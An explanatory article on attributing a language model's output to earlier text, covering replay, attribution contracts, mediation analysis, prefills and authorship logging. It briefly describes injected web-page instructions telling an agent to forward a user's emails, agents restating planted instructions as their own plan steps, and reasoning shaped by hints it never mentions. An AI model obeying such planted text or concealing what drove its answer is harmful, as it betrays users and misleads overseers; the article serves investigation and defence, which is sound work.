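# Tracing a language model's output back to text it generated earlier

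## How a language model reads its own earlier text

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes how likely each possible next piece of text is. Chatbots, coding assistants and AI agents run on such models. To produce a reply, the system picks a next piece, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. By the end of a long answer, much of the model's input is text it generated itself. When the answer is wrong, or an agent does something nobody asked for, an investigator wants to know where the words responsible came from. The source may be the user's request, a web page the agent fetched, or a sentence the model wrote a thousand words earlier.

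### One token at a time

The pieces are tokens: words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Write x for the prompt and y₁, y₂ and so on for the tokens of the output. The model assigns the whole output y the probability

p(y | x) = ∏ₜ p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

which is the product, over all steps t, of the probability of each token given the prompt and every token generated before it. With invented numbers: if "14" has a probability of 0.5 as the first token, and "March" has 0.8 once "14" is in place, then the output "14 March" has a probability of 0.4. At each step the system draws one token from the distribution, usually with some deliberate randomness.

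Each token a language model generates is an output at the step that produces it and an input at every later step. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) starts from this double role. The question "what explains the output?" has a plain meaning for an image classifier, which has one input and one output, but it can mean several different things for a language model.

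Nearly all current models are transformers, networks that pass text through a stack of layers in which each position can use information from the positions before it. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) divides generation into two phases. In the first, the model processes the entire prompt at once and stores the intermediate results in a cache. In the second, it generates one token at a time, using everything in the cache and adding an entry for each new token. The model uses cache entries from the prompt and from its own output in the same way when it generates later tokens.

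A model can work from a limited amount of text, called its context window. Anthropic's Claude documentation page *Context windows* states that the response counts towards this limit, along with everything in the request. Recent Claude models have a window of one million tokens and can generate up to 128,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, in a single request. The response then becomes part of the input for the next turn.

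### What a modern context contains

A context today combines text from different sources. The main division is between own text, which the model generated earlier in the same context, and outside text, which is everything else.

| Kind of text | Who wrote it | Own or outside |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The developer of the application | Outside |
| User prompt | The user | Outside |
| Retrieved document | The document's author; a search step put it in the context | Outside |
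| Tool result | The program or website the model called | Outside |
| Injected text | A third party who wants the model to follow planted instructions | Outside |
| Reasoning | The model, before or between its visible replies | Own |
| Earlier answers and tool calls | The model | Own |
| Summary of the conversation so far | Usually the model | Own |
| Prefill | Someone else, writing in the model's turn | Outside |

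Injected text is usually part of a retrieved document or a tool result, such as a web page that includes an instruction for any visiting AI agent to forward the user's emails.

Reasoning is the text in which a model restates the problem, tries approaches and checks results before it answers. Whether old reasoning stays in the context depends on the model. Anthropic's service keeps it by default for Claude Opus 4.5 and later Opus models, and strips it from earlier turns for older Opus models. According to OpenAI's guide to reasoning models, the GPT-5.6 models also receive reasoning from earlier turns by default, while models released before them do not. When it is kept, a sentence of reasoning from turn two can directly affect what the model writes in turn nine.

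Summaries also complicate tracing. Anthropic's *Compaction* describes a procedure in which the model summarises the conversation once it passes a set length, and later requests drop every message before the summary. A contract or an email that the user supplied at the start may then survive only in the model's paraphrase, in which case it affects later output only through text the model wrote.

A prefill is text that someone else writes as the opening of a model's reply, so it looks like the model's own text. The model continues from where it stops. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* once recommended the technique to developers to enforce a format or skip a preamble. Safety researchers use it to study how a model continues from text it did not generate. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, placed prefills in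 three positions (inside the reasoning, at the start of the answer, and as a complete earlier turn) and found that some recent models can sometimes tell that the text is not their own.

### Replaying a finished transcript

In a standard transformer, the internal states at any position depend only on the model's weights and the tokens up to that position. An investigator can therefore work from a saved transcript, which is much easier than studying the model as it writes. The investigator feeds the transcript back through the model in one pass, generating nothing new, and reads off the probability the model gave each token when it wrote it. This is usually called a replay.

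A language model passes little from one generation step to the next. *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes how only the sampled token returns to the bottom of the stack, while the model discards the final layer's state. Intermediate states persist in the cache and hold more information than the tokens at their positions. But the model computes these states from the tokens, so running it on the same tokens again rebuilds them, whether the model, a user or a researcher first wrote those tokens.

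The same paper proposes an architecture for which this fails. When the model generates text, each new token is combined with the final-layer state from the previous step before it enters the model. Prompt tokens normally enter without that state. The same sentence therefore produces different internal states depending on whether the model wrote it or received it, and an ordinary one-pass replay does not recover the original states. So far these are research models with one billion parameters, but an investigator should still check which kind of model produced a transcript before trusting a replay of it.

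Authorship can also matter in a standard transformer, because the tokens themselves can indicate which model wrote them. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) had five chat models answer the same 20 prompts, then fed each model's answers to all five. Each model predicted the next token with less uncertainty when the text was its own. The gap was 0.1 to 0.4 nats (a unit of uncertainty) in models of around 70 billion parameters and close to zero at around two billion. Llama-3.1-70B showed no such gap before chat training. They attribute part of the effect to the fact that a model's own text consists mostly of tokens it already considered likely, since unsurprising input leads to more confident output. The effect appeared when finished text was fed through the models, so it does not undermine replay.

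Rounding differences in the hardware's arithmetic slightly disturb a replay. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) distinguishes the intended randomness of sampling from an unintended kind, in which the probabilities themselves fluctuate between identical requests to a commercial service. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), the largest cause is that servers process many users' requests in batches of varying size. Batch size changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and when numbers are rounded, the order affects the result. Routines written to give the same result at any batch size remove the problem. Higher precision also helps. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size, and found that 32-bit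 arithmetic effectively removes the variation seen with 16-bit numbers. When a model generates new text, a rounding difference can change which of two nearly tied tokens it picks, and the rest of the text can then differ. Rounding matters less in a replay because the tokens are already fixed.

A transcript records only the tokens the model drew, not the others it might have drawn. Replaying the transcript through the model recovers the probabilities of those other tokens, but it cannot show what the model would have written after them. That requires resampling, which means having the model write again from the chosen point many times and comparing the outcomes.

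The other gap is hidden reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, no setting returns Claude's raw reasoning. Developers get either a summary written by a different model or an empty field, along with an encrypted copy to send back on the next turn. OpenAI's reasoning tokens are also invisible to the developer, though they take up space in the context. The model may therefore be working from several thousand words that an investigator cannot see. A leaked or shared transcript is even harder to investigate. On several recent Claude models, only the account that created a block of reasoning, or a linked account, can have the service read it back, according to an Anthropic support page. An investigator also cannot give Claude Fable 5.1 half of an edited answer and ask it to continue, because Anthropic's *Migration guide* lists prefilling among the requests that return an error. Complete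 replays are therefore possible only for people working with open-weight models or for the companies themselves.

### Direct and indirect influence

Attribution means replaying a transcript through a model to try to score each earlier piece of text by how much it contributed to a chosen piece of output. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) defines a basic attribution method, which takes the model, one generated token and all the tokens before it, and returns a score for each earlier token's direct effect on the generated token.

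A document can influence an answer directly, or indirectly through text the model wrote in between. In an invented example, a user attaches a dishwasher's warranty contract, which gives an end date of 14 March 2027, and asks when the cover ends. The model writes notes that include "cover ends 14 March 2027", works through other clauses, and then answers that the warranty runs until 14 March 2027. The date in the answer very possibly came from the notes, which are nearer and already have it in a convenient form. If so, changing the date in the contract but not in the notes might hardly alter the answer, so the contract's direct influence would be small. Its indirect influence would be large, because the notes would not contain the date without the contract.

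If the model had mistakenly written "14 May 2027" in its notes, the answer would say May even though the contract had the right date. Scores for the answer alone could look the same in both cases, with most of the credit going to the notes. To tell a faithful copy from a mistake, one has to trace the notes back to their source as well.

People do stop tracing too early. Nguyen describes someone debugging a summary that contains a fact missing from the source document. An attribution method puts most of the score on the words of the summary just before the false one. These scores show which tokens helped predict the next token, but not which part of the document, if any, led the model toward the error, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the document played no part. Walker and Ewetz find a related fault in many existing tools, which score generated tokens against the prompt and ignore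 the influence of generated text. In the dishwasher example, such a tool would discard the notes and report only the weak direct link to the contract.

### An older question from machine translation

Researchers in machine translation faced a simpler version of the problem before chatbots were common. A neural translation system also produces its output word by word, basing each word on the source sentence and the translation so far. Such systems sometimes produced fluent sentences that had little to do with the source. The usual explanation was that the translation so far had too much influence, but nobody had measured that influence explicitly.

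Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2021), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, did so with a technique called layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts from the model's score for its top candidate for the next token and passes that amount backwards through the network, dividing it at each layer so that the total stays constant. What arrives at the input is a set of shares that add up to one:

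Rₜ(source) + Rₜ(translation so far) = 1

The source has the whole share for the first token, since there is no translation yet. The main experiments used an English-to-French transformer trained on a million sentence pairs, with results averaged over 1,000 pairs of equal length.

The source's share of the influence fell as the translation grew, and it dropped sharply at the end-of-sentence token. Voita and colleagues then changed the text the model had to continue. When that text came from an unrelated French sentence, the source had less influence at every later position, even if the text was only one token long. When it was the model's own translation, the source had more influence than when it was a human reference translation, perhaps because the model's translations are simpler. So continuing its own text did not in itself make the model rely less on the source.

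Training also affected how much influence the source had. In ordinary training, a translation model continues only from correct text, but in use it continues from its own output, which may contain mistakes. The source kept the most influence in a model trained with a method that avoids this mismatch, when that model was given unrelated text. More training data also increased the source's share of the influence.

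The method has limits that later work inherited or had to work around. It counts only positive contributions, which Voita and colleagues chose after heatmaps showed unreasonable patterns under the alternative. It also stops after one step, measuring the share that comes from the translation so far without tracing where that translation got its content. This simplification is tolerable for sentences of about 20 tokens with the source available throughout, but much less so for an agent that has written a hundred thousand tokens of notes and whose original instructions may survive only as a summary.

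Developers read a model's written reasoning to check how it reached a decision, but this is of little use if the decision did not rest on that reasoning. Security teams investigating an injection may find that the agent restated the planted instruction as a step in its own plan before acting on it, so the direct evidence links the action to the agent's words rather than the attacker's. A model can also misread a figure in a document, repeat the error in its notes and summary, and keep using it after someone has corrected the document.

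## Deciding which question the trace should answer

An investigator needs a different kind of trace to audit written reasoning, to trace an injection, or to find a copied error, even when all three start from the same sentence of output. The investigator therefore has to choose the question before computing anything.

*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) separates two meanings of "attribution". Corroborative attribution looks for text that supports an output, while contributive attribution, which includes tracing, looks for whatever caused it. A citation is corroborative. In the dishwasher example, the contract supports the answer "14 March 2027" whether the model took the date from the contract, from its notes or from a lucky guess.

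### The Attribution Contract

Nguyen proposes that anyone who reports attribution scores should first state five things, which together make up an Attribution Contract:

- the score explained, which is a number the model computes, such as a token's probability or its logit (the raw value before the model converts values into probabilities)
- what the analyst holds fixed
- the target, meaning the piece of output to explain
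- the generation process, which for most language models runs from left to right
- the spans allowed to receive credit, which may be tokens, sentences, reasoning steps or whole turns

Text that the analyst holds fixed stays in the model's input and still affects the prediction, but it gets no credit because the method never varies it.

Nguyen gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". Under what Nguyen calls the local next-token contract, all earlier text is eligible for credit, and most of the credit for "noir" goes to "Le chien est". This makes sense because a masculine French adjective is likely after those three words. Under the prompt-conditioned contract, the analyst holds "Le chien est" fixed and allows credit only to the prompt. The model, target and score are the same, but the credit now concentrates on "black".

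The span-level contract also restricts credit to the prompt, but its target is the whole French sentence. Its score is the log-probability of that sentence, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. "Dog" can now receive credit for "chien", as well as "black" for "noir". The French sentence stays fixed, so deleting a word from the prompt changes the score by the sum of that word's direct effects on each token. For a long reply that includes notes, this measures how much the prompt raised the probability of the whole transcript, which can be quite different from its effect on the last line.

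Published tools often don't state these choices explicitly. In Nguyen's classification, the toolkits Inseq and Captum typically explain one next token and can credit text the model generated earlier, while ContextCite explains a finished response and credits only parts of the supplied context. A benchmark that ranks such tools may be comparing answers to different questions.

### The self-attribution fallacy

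In Nguyen's case of the hallucinated summary, most of the credit for an invented fact went to the words of the summary just before it. Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for reading such a local next-token result as evidence about the source document. The mistake matters in practice because the possible explanations call for different repairs. The developer should look at how the model generates text if the model's own phrasing led it to the false fact, or at a passage in the document if that passage led it there. To measure the document's influence, Nguyen would let only the document receive credit, hold the summary fixed up to the false words, and take those words as the target.

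This remedy can fail when the model misread the document in an earlier sentence and the false words follow from that misreading. The document affected the false words through the earlier sentences of the summary, so holding those sentences fixed hides its effect, and the document may score low again. To trace an error that builds up over several sentences, the investigator has to let the earlier sentences change too.

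Nguyen measured how much credit own text receives, using a method called Integrated Gradients. A model receives each token as an embedding, a list of numbers that stands for the token. Integrated Gradients starts from an input x′ in which all these numbers are zero, moves in small steps to the real input x, and adds up how strongly the score f responds to each number along the way:

Aᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

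In theory the credits Aᵢ add up to f(x) − f(x′), the full change in the score. Researchers call this property completeness.

OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open-weight model, answered 120 questions from the Natural Questions Open dataset in at most 16 tokens each. With the logit of each generated token as the score, the tokens the model had already generated received 29% of the credit on average, the question 25%, and the system prompt 10%. The remaining 36% went to the chat template, the markers that separate turns. Much of that went to the very first token, which tends to attract attention despite carrying no content. The average target token had fewer than eight generated tokens before it, yet these received more credit than the question. Their share could well be higher in a long reasoning trace, but short factual answers are a poor basis for estimating how much higher.

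Nguyen then changed one element of the contract at a time and compared how the method ranked the prompt's tokens. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the order didn't change.

| Change to the contract | Rank correlation | Overlap of the top five tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Own text held fixed and no longer eligible | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Score: log-probability instead of logit | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Score: probability instead of logit | 0.62 | 0.54 |
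| Score: probability instead of log-probability | 0.47 | 0.43 |

The order of the prompt's tokens changes when the model's own text is left off the list. This happens because the fixed text keeps its real value along the whole path instead of fading in from zero, which changes the prompt's gradients too. A method that deletes one span at a time would give the prompt's tokens the same scores either way, so the 0.63 is partly a result of using Integrated Gradients.

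The effect of the choice of score is more surprising, since a token's probability and its log-probability always rise and fall together. At any point, their gradients also rank the input in the same order, because ∇p = p ∇log p. But Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path where p changes, so the two scores weight the steps differently. Swapping the logit for the log-probability, a detail that is easy to leave out of a write-up, changed the ranking of the prompt about as much as changing the question did.

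Some of this reordering may be numerical noise. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks. As the input moves along the path, the router's selection can change, making the score jump in a way that gradients do not capture. On 60 of the questions, the median unexplained share of the score change was 56% with 20 steps, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. When Nguyen held the router to the selection it had made on the real input, the share fell steadily, from 37% at 50 steps to 17% at 200. The analyst can therefore hold fixed the router's selections inside the model as well as text.

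Nguyen had to switch models to vary the generation process. Steerling-8B is a diffusion model, which starts from a masked sequence and fills it in over several passes. The order in which it fills in the sequence is set during generation. Its unexplained share generally shrank with more steps, to 13% at 2,048 steps. The two models also differ in size, architecture and training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the generation process.

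The OLMoE rankings were useful despite their large completeness errors. Deleting tokens in order of credit lowered the score faster than deleting them at random for 91% of targets, and restoring them in that order beat a random order for 78%. The size of the completeness error was only weakly related to success. Nguyen's rule is that a test should follow the contract by varying only the eligible spans, holding the rest fixed, and measuring the change in the same score. When the target is a whole passage, the tester should rescore the original words rather than let the model write a new passage, which would measure something else.

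### Direct, indirect and total influence

Statisticians use mediation analysis to separate a cause's direct effect from its indirect effects, which pass through intermediate steps. In *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper that first appeared in 2001, Pearl (2013) describes a contraceptive pill that doctors suspected of causing thrombosis. The pill also prevents pregnancy, which raises the risk of thrombosis, so its direct effect is harmful but its indirect effect is protective. A study that measures only the total effect could miss the harm. In a transcript, the intermediate step is text the model wrote between the suspected source and the target.

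Take an invented example. A user's prompt contains a hint H that favours one option in a multiple-choice question. The model may or may not write a certain reasoning step c before answering. With the hint, c appears with probability 0.9, and without it, 0.2. The probability of the hinted answer depends on both:

| | Step c written | Step c not written |
|---|---|---|
| Hint H in the prompt | 0.95 | 0.40 |
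| No hint | 0.90 | 0.30 |

Suppose the transcript contains both H and c. Deleting the hint while holding c fixed lowers the answer's probability from 0.95 to 0.90, so the hint's direct influence is 0.05. Pearl calls this a controlled direct effect. Its size depends on the text held fixed, and in a transcript without c it would be 0.10. Deleting c while keeping the hint lowers the probability by 0.55, so scores for this answer would make the hint look almost irrelevant next to the model's own reasoning.

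If the model may write its reasoning afresh, the picture changes:

with the hint: 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.895

without the hint: 0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.42

The hint's total influence is the difference, 0.475, which is more than nine times its direct influence in the transcript. Most of this influence comes from the hint making step c likely.

Pearl uses "natural" effects to measure how much passes through c. For the natural indirect effect, the hint is absent but c appears as often as it would with the hint. The answer then has a probability of 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.84, which is 0.42 above the starting point. For the natural direct effect, the hint is present but c appears only as often as it would without the hint. The probability is then 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.51, a rise of 0.09.

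The two effects add up to 0.51, which is more than the total of 0.475, because the hint and the step partly substitute for each other. The hint adds 0.10 when c is missing but only 0.05 when c is present. Pearl proves that the total equals the indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change. Removing the hint while keeping c as common as it was with the hint changes the probability by −0.055, and 0.42 + 0.055 is 0.475. The direct and indirect effects add up to the total in linear systems, but language models are not linear. The share of the hint's influence that went through the reasoning therefore has no unique value. Dividing the indirect effect by the total gives 88%, while subtracting the direct effect's share from 100% gives 81%.

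Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, measured these effects with real hints, such as a line stating that a Stanford professor favours a certain option. They had models reason about each question with and without the hint, then swapped the reasoning. They measured the direct effect by adding the hint to the prompt while keeping the reasoning written without it, and the indirect effect by putting the reasoning written with the hint after the prompt that lacked it. They used cases in which a judge model found no mention of the hint in the reasoning, but the judge made many mistakes.

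With the professor hint, the indirect effect was distinguishable from zero for all three small models on all three datasets. It was larger than the direct effect for Llama-3-8B on two datasets and smaller for gemma-3-4b on two datasets. When the hint was metadata that gave the answer away, the direct effect was generally larger. For Qwen-3-32B, a larger reasoning model, the indirect effect of the metadata hint was negative, meaning that the reasoning it wrote under the hint made the hinted answer less likely. An investigator therefore cannot assume a typical split for a new transcript. Estimating the total requires resampling. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) did this by moving hinted reasoning into a prompt without the hint and letting the model continue from there.

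"Held fixed" is also ambiguous because it can refer to the words or to the model's internal states for those words. An analyst who changes the date in the dishwasher contract can leave the words of the notes alone, but the model will recompute its states for them, because those states depend on everything before them. *Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) showed that such states can determine which source a model reports for its answer. The researchers paired runs in which four open-weight models gave the same answer to the same question, for instance "Paris", once with a document that stated the answer and once with an irrelevant or neutral one. Asked afterwards for the source, a model would normally name the document in the first run and its own knowledge in the second. When the researchers swapped the cached states for the question and answer between the runs,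 the model's report switched every time, even though the words of the question and answer were the same. Removing or replacing the document's states after the answer never changed the report.

The experiment used short dialogues about simple facts and included only runs in which the unedited model had reported the expected source. Even so, it shows that fixing the words does not fix everything the model has stored about them. If direct influence means influence that remains when the text in between is held fixed, it includes whatever the document adds to the stored states of later words. A stricter version would freeze those states too, which requires access to the model's cache.

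### Authorship, trained knowledge and chance

Deleting one of the model's notes removes both what the note said and the context's marking of it as the model's own, and either could have mattered. An investigator can test the content by changing the words but leaving them in the model's turn, and test the marking by moving the same words to the user's turn. The marking can have its own effect. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that models judge the same action more leniently in their own turn than in the user's, but that a sentence stating that they wrote it does not by itself produce this leniency. Who actually wrote the words is another variable, because a model's own phrasing is usually more predictable to it, whichever turn it appears in.

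A passage can get a low score because it is irrelevant or because the model already learned its content in training. In either case, deleting the passage may leave the answer unchanged. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested whether attribution methods can distinguish the two cases. They further trained three open-weight models on a set of cybersecurity documents, then asked questions with six passages attached, three from those documents and three from documents kept out of the training. They adapted four attribution methods to label each passage as known or new. The best result was 52% correct, compared with 50% for guessing.

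The "new" passages may contain facts from the models' original training, so some of the labels may be wrong. The methods were also not designed for this task. Still, results this close to chance give no reason to treat a low score as proof of irrelevance.

The extra training also changed how the methods ranked the passages. Trinh and colleagues consider this a fault, because a passage supports the answer just as well after the model has learned its content. But it may be the right result for someone asking about causes, since a model that knows a fact depends less on the page that states it. A better way to separate the context from stored knowledge is to start with cases where only one is available. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to generate paired examples that force a model to answer from one or the other.

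Finally, the trace has to account for chance. In the invented hint example, the model gives the hinted answer in 895 of 1,000 runs with the hint and 420 of 1,000 without it. If every run that succeeds without the hint also succeeds with it, 475 of the 895 answers needed the hint. But the hint might also have spoiled some runs. If all 105 runs that failed with the hint would have succeeded without it, only 315 of the 895 would have succeeded anyway, and 580 needed the hint. The probabilities alone place the share that needed the hint between 53% and 65%, and they cannot show whether the answer in a particular transcript needed it.

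Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, get a definite answer by making the sampler's randomness explicit. At each step, their sampler draws a random number uᵥ for every token v in the vocabulary, from a distribution called the Gumbel distribution, and picks the token with the largest value of

log p(v) + uᵥ

This samples each token with exactly the probability the model assigned to it. The random numbers can then stay the same while the text changes. In their illustration, a model writes that its favourite colour is blue, the colour of the sea. If someone changes "blue" to "purple" and the model continues with new random numbers, the rest of the reply thanks the user for asking. With the original random numbers, the reply instead adds that purple is the colour of lavender, which follows the same pattern as the first reply.

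Chatzi and colleagues store the state of the random number generator at every step, because reusing a random seed is not enough when an edited input has a different number of tokens. Ordinary transcripts don't include these states. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses the same technique to produce alternative versions of student writing, replaying recorded noise after a change to the model's input.

The answer still depends on the choice of sampler, because other samplers could produce the same probabilities but choose different tokens after an edit. The Gumbel version tends to keep the original token unless the edit makes another token relatively more likely. This is a sensible convention, but nothing in the language model requires it.

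The table matches practical questions to contracts. A base scorer is an attribution method that scores only direct influence. Recursive attribution repeats that scoring on influential text the model generated itself, until it reaches text the model did not generate.

| Practical question | Target | Text to hold fixed | Eligible spans | Kind of method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which earlier words made this word likely? | One token | None | All earlier text | Base scorer |
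| Which part of the document does this sentence draw on directly? | The sentence | Own text before it | The document | Base scorer limited to the document |
| Which outside text does this sentence go back to? | The sentence | None; own text may change | All outside text | Recursive attribution, checked by resampling |
| Did the hint work through the reasoning? | The answer | The reasoning, then the prompt | The hint and the reasoning | Mediation analysis with swapped reasoning |
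| Does it matter that the text is marked as the model's own? | The later answer or judgement | The words | The author marking | Same words in different turns |
| Did the model read this or already know it? | The answer | The question | The document, compared with trained knowledge | Paired cases with only one source available |
| Would this particular run have gone differently? | The rest of the output | Text before the edit, and the sampler's random numbers | The edited span | Rerun with recorded randomness |

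## Labelling each piece of text by who wrote it

An investigator gives every span of text an origin label, which records who wrote it: the user, a tool, a document's author, the model, or someone editing the model's turn. Recursive attribution stops when it reaches text the model didn't write, so one wrong label can end a trace too early or make it continue past the true source.

Chat formats divide the context into turns and mark each one as the system prompt's, the user's, a tool's or the model's. These role markers record which turn a piece of text is in, not who wrote it. Someone else can write the start of the model's turn with a prefill, and those tokens are the same as if the model had generated them.

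Sometimes the turn doesn't identify the right model. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how Anthropic screened prompts before they reached Claude Fable 5. In Anthropic's own apps, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered flagged prompts instead. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, recorded the switch in a separate log event rather than in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had done which task. Replaying one of Opus 4.8's answers through Fable 5 would give probabilities that weren't used to generate it.

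The model receives the finished context as a single sequence of tokens, with no record of how each token got there. Labels therefore have to come from logs that the software writes while it assembles the context.

### What to store

LMSYS (2026) describes an agent's run as a chain of model calls, tool outputs, resumed generations and messages from the harness, the program that runs the agent. For each call, a log should contain:

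- the exact tokens that went in and came out, including role markers
- the model version and the sampling settings
- each tool call and its result
- every edit to the model's turn, with the text before and after and the name of whoever made it
- failed or discarded attempts, and the point from which the model started again
- the full text that a summary later replaced

The software needs to save the tokens as well as the words, because the same string can correspond to several token sequences. For example, a model might write "warranty" as two tokens, and if the software saves only the text, the next call might encode the word as one token. vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift* describes this problem in agent training, and NVIDIA lists it as one of three causes of mismatched log-probabilities between generation and training. A replay from saved text has the same problem, since it would compute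 the probability of a token the model never chose.

vLLM, a program for running open-weight models, can return the exact token numbers of both prompt and output. Commercial services are less helpful. Microsoft notes in its documentation for Agent-lightning, a framework for training agents, that OpenAI's public service returns log-probabilities but no token numbers.

Ordinary logging may not keep the text of messages. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of an open standard for monitoring software, recommends recording how many tokens each call used but makes recording the messages optional. If a developer turns this on, each message has a role and a list of parts, and an identifier links a tool call to its result. The sample messages in OpenTelemetry's *LLM call examples* have no field for the author, so a developer who wants one has to add it.

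Discarded attempts matter for two reasons. First, if a harness rejects a malformed tool call and asks again, the rejected call may still be in the context when the model tries again, even if the final transcript omits it. Second, if a user regenerates an answer five times and keeps the last, the model wrote the answer but the user selected it. To trace a sentence in a summary, an investigator needs the input to the call that produced it, but compaction removes that input from the context.

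The log should also contain the request exactly as it reached the model, because a chat viewer can leave things out. Wang and colleagues discovered this while studying prefills with Inspect, an evaluation tool that stored an identifier with each message from GPT-5.2. When they reloaded saved transcripts and sent them to another model, Inspect sometimes added the identifier to the end of the assistant's turn as a block of encoded text. The viewer didn't show the block, which appeared only in the raw requests. Claude Opus 4.5 cited it as a reason for concluding that it had not written the turn.

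### Text with more than one author

A label should record who chose the words and leave open where the content came from. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes a document's prose (its wording) from its ideas (what its author decided to say). A model's summary of a web page has the model's prose and mostly the page's ideas, so its origin label should be "model". Labelling it "web page" would assume the result that the attribution method is supposed to find, and would hide any mistakes the model made while summarising.

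Copied text is harder to label. Suppose an agent searches for "dishwasher warranty transfer fee" and the results page opens by repeating the query. The phrase is now in a tool result, but the model wrote it. If the whole result is labelled "tool", a trace will stop at the phrase and attribute it to an outside source. The same thing happens when an agent saves a plan to a file and reads it back later. The unchanged lines are the model's own text, even though they arrive in a tool result, but any lines that a user or another program has since edited are outside text.

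It helps to record the turn and the author separately, and to link each copy to the span it repeats.

| Case | Turn it appears in | Who wrote the words | What else to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool result that echoes the call | Tool | The model for the echo, the tool for the rest | The call it repeats |
| File the agent wrote and later reads | Tool | The model, for lines nobody has changed | Each version of the file |
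| Summary of a web page | Model, or tool if a separate program summarises | Whichever model wrote it | The page as the agent received it |
| Memory from an earlier session | Often system or tool | Usually the model, in a different context | The earlier session |
| User pasting back an answer | User | The model, except where the user changed it | The original answer |
| Prefill | Model | Whoever supplied it | The token at which the model took over |

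Software can find exact copies by comparing strings, but a match is weak evidence of copying when the string is short. "14 March 2027" might appear in a contract, the model's notes and a tool result even if the tool didn't copy it from the contract or the notes. A log of file writes and tool arguments shows whether it did.

Memories are hard to label because the same model may have written them, but in another context. They count as outside text, so a trace of the current session can stop when it reaches one. If the memory turns out to be wrong, the investigator can open the log of the earlier session and start a new trace with the memory as the target. The same applies to an answer that the user pastes in from a different conversation.

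### Choosing the unit

The log should label each token by who wrote it, whatever unit the later analysis uses, because an analyst can merge token labels into sentences, steps or turns but cannot divide a turn that has only one label. In one test by Wang and colleagues, the prefill was about 25 words long and broke off mid-sentence, and the model finished the sentence. A scorer that treats that sentence as one span will credit the model with words it didn't write.

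Tokens are usually too small a unit for the analysis itself. The token "14" means little without the rest of its date, and a long transcript has too many tokens for anyone to read through their scores. Sentences are a good unit for written reasoning because each one tends to contain a single claim or calculation.

For long agent runs, it is practical to treat each call to the model as one step. NVIDIA's documentation writes such a run as U [R C TC] T [R C TC] T [C] U, where U is a user message, T a tool response, R reasoning, C a visible reply and TC a tool call, and each pair of brackets encloses the output of one call. If nobody has edited the run, the model wrote everything inside the brackets, and the boundaries come directly from the log. A call can contain thousands of words of reasoning, so after finding the important call, an investigator may have to go back to using sentences as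 steps within it.

Turns are the coarsest unit to label. They are convenient for a first look at a long conversation, but one turn can combine a prefill, the model's continuation and several tool calls. The template tokens that separate turns should have their own label, because none of the participants wrote them. In Nguyen's measurements, Integrated Gradients assigned these tokens 36% of the credit, enough to distort the total of any author they are counted under.

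### Looking for authorship in a replay

Investigators receive many transcripts without logs. If the model's weights are available, running the transcript through the model again might help recover the missing labels, because chat models process their own text a little differently from other text.

G. and Lindsey measured this difference with entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and low when it strongly favours one:

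H = −∑ᵥ p(v) log p(v)

Each of the five chat models had its lowest entropy on its own answers, so the cause can't simply be that one model writes unusually predictable text.

Entropy was three to four times lower on a model's own text. For Llama-3.1-70B, the median was 0.02 nats on its own chat replies and 1.74 on ordinary web pages. But the replies and web pages also differ in subject, style and formatting. The gap between chat replies from different models was at most about 0.4 nats, and it shrank as models got larger. An investigator who suspects that someone edited a reply will usually be looking for this smaller difference.

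The gap also depends on the model's stage of training and on where the text appears. G. and Lindsey followed OLMo-3 32B, an open model with published checkpoints, through its training. The base model showed no gap. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, its own text had lower entropy than other models' text only when it appeared in the assistant's turn. In the user's turn, or with no chat formatting, its own text had higher entropy. Training on preferences between answers then produced the gap in all three formats, and reinforcement learning widened it. Judging by entropy, an answer that a user pasted back to the model just after supervised fine-tuning would have looked like someone else's work.

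When Llama was instructed to play one character, it also had higher entropy on text it had written as a different character, so a change in the system prompt could look like a change of author.

A more direct check compares the tokens in the transcript with the model's predictions. The surprise of a token is S = −log p, where p is the probability the model gave it. If the model samples from its unmodified probabilities, the expected surprise equals the entropy H of those probabilities, so S − H should average about zero over a long stretch of the model's own text. Suppose a model gives "until" a probability of 0.9 and "through" 0.1, which makes the entropy 0.33 nats. S − H is then −0.22 for "until" and 1.98 for "through". The model picks "through" one time in ten, so the average is zero. If an editor used "through" half the time, the average would be 0.88.

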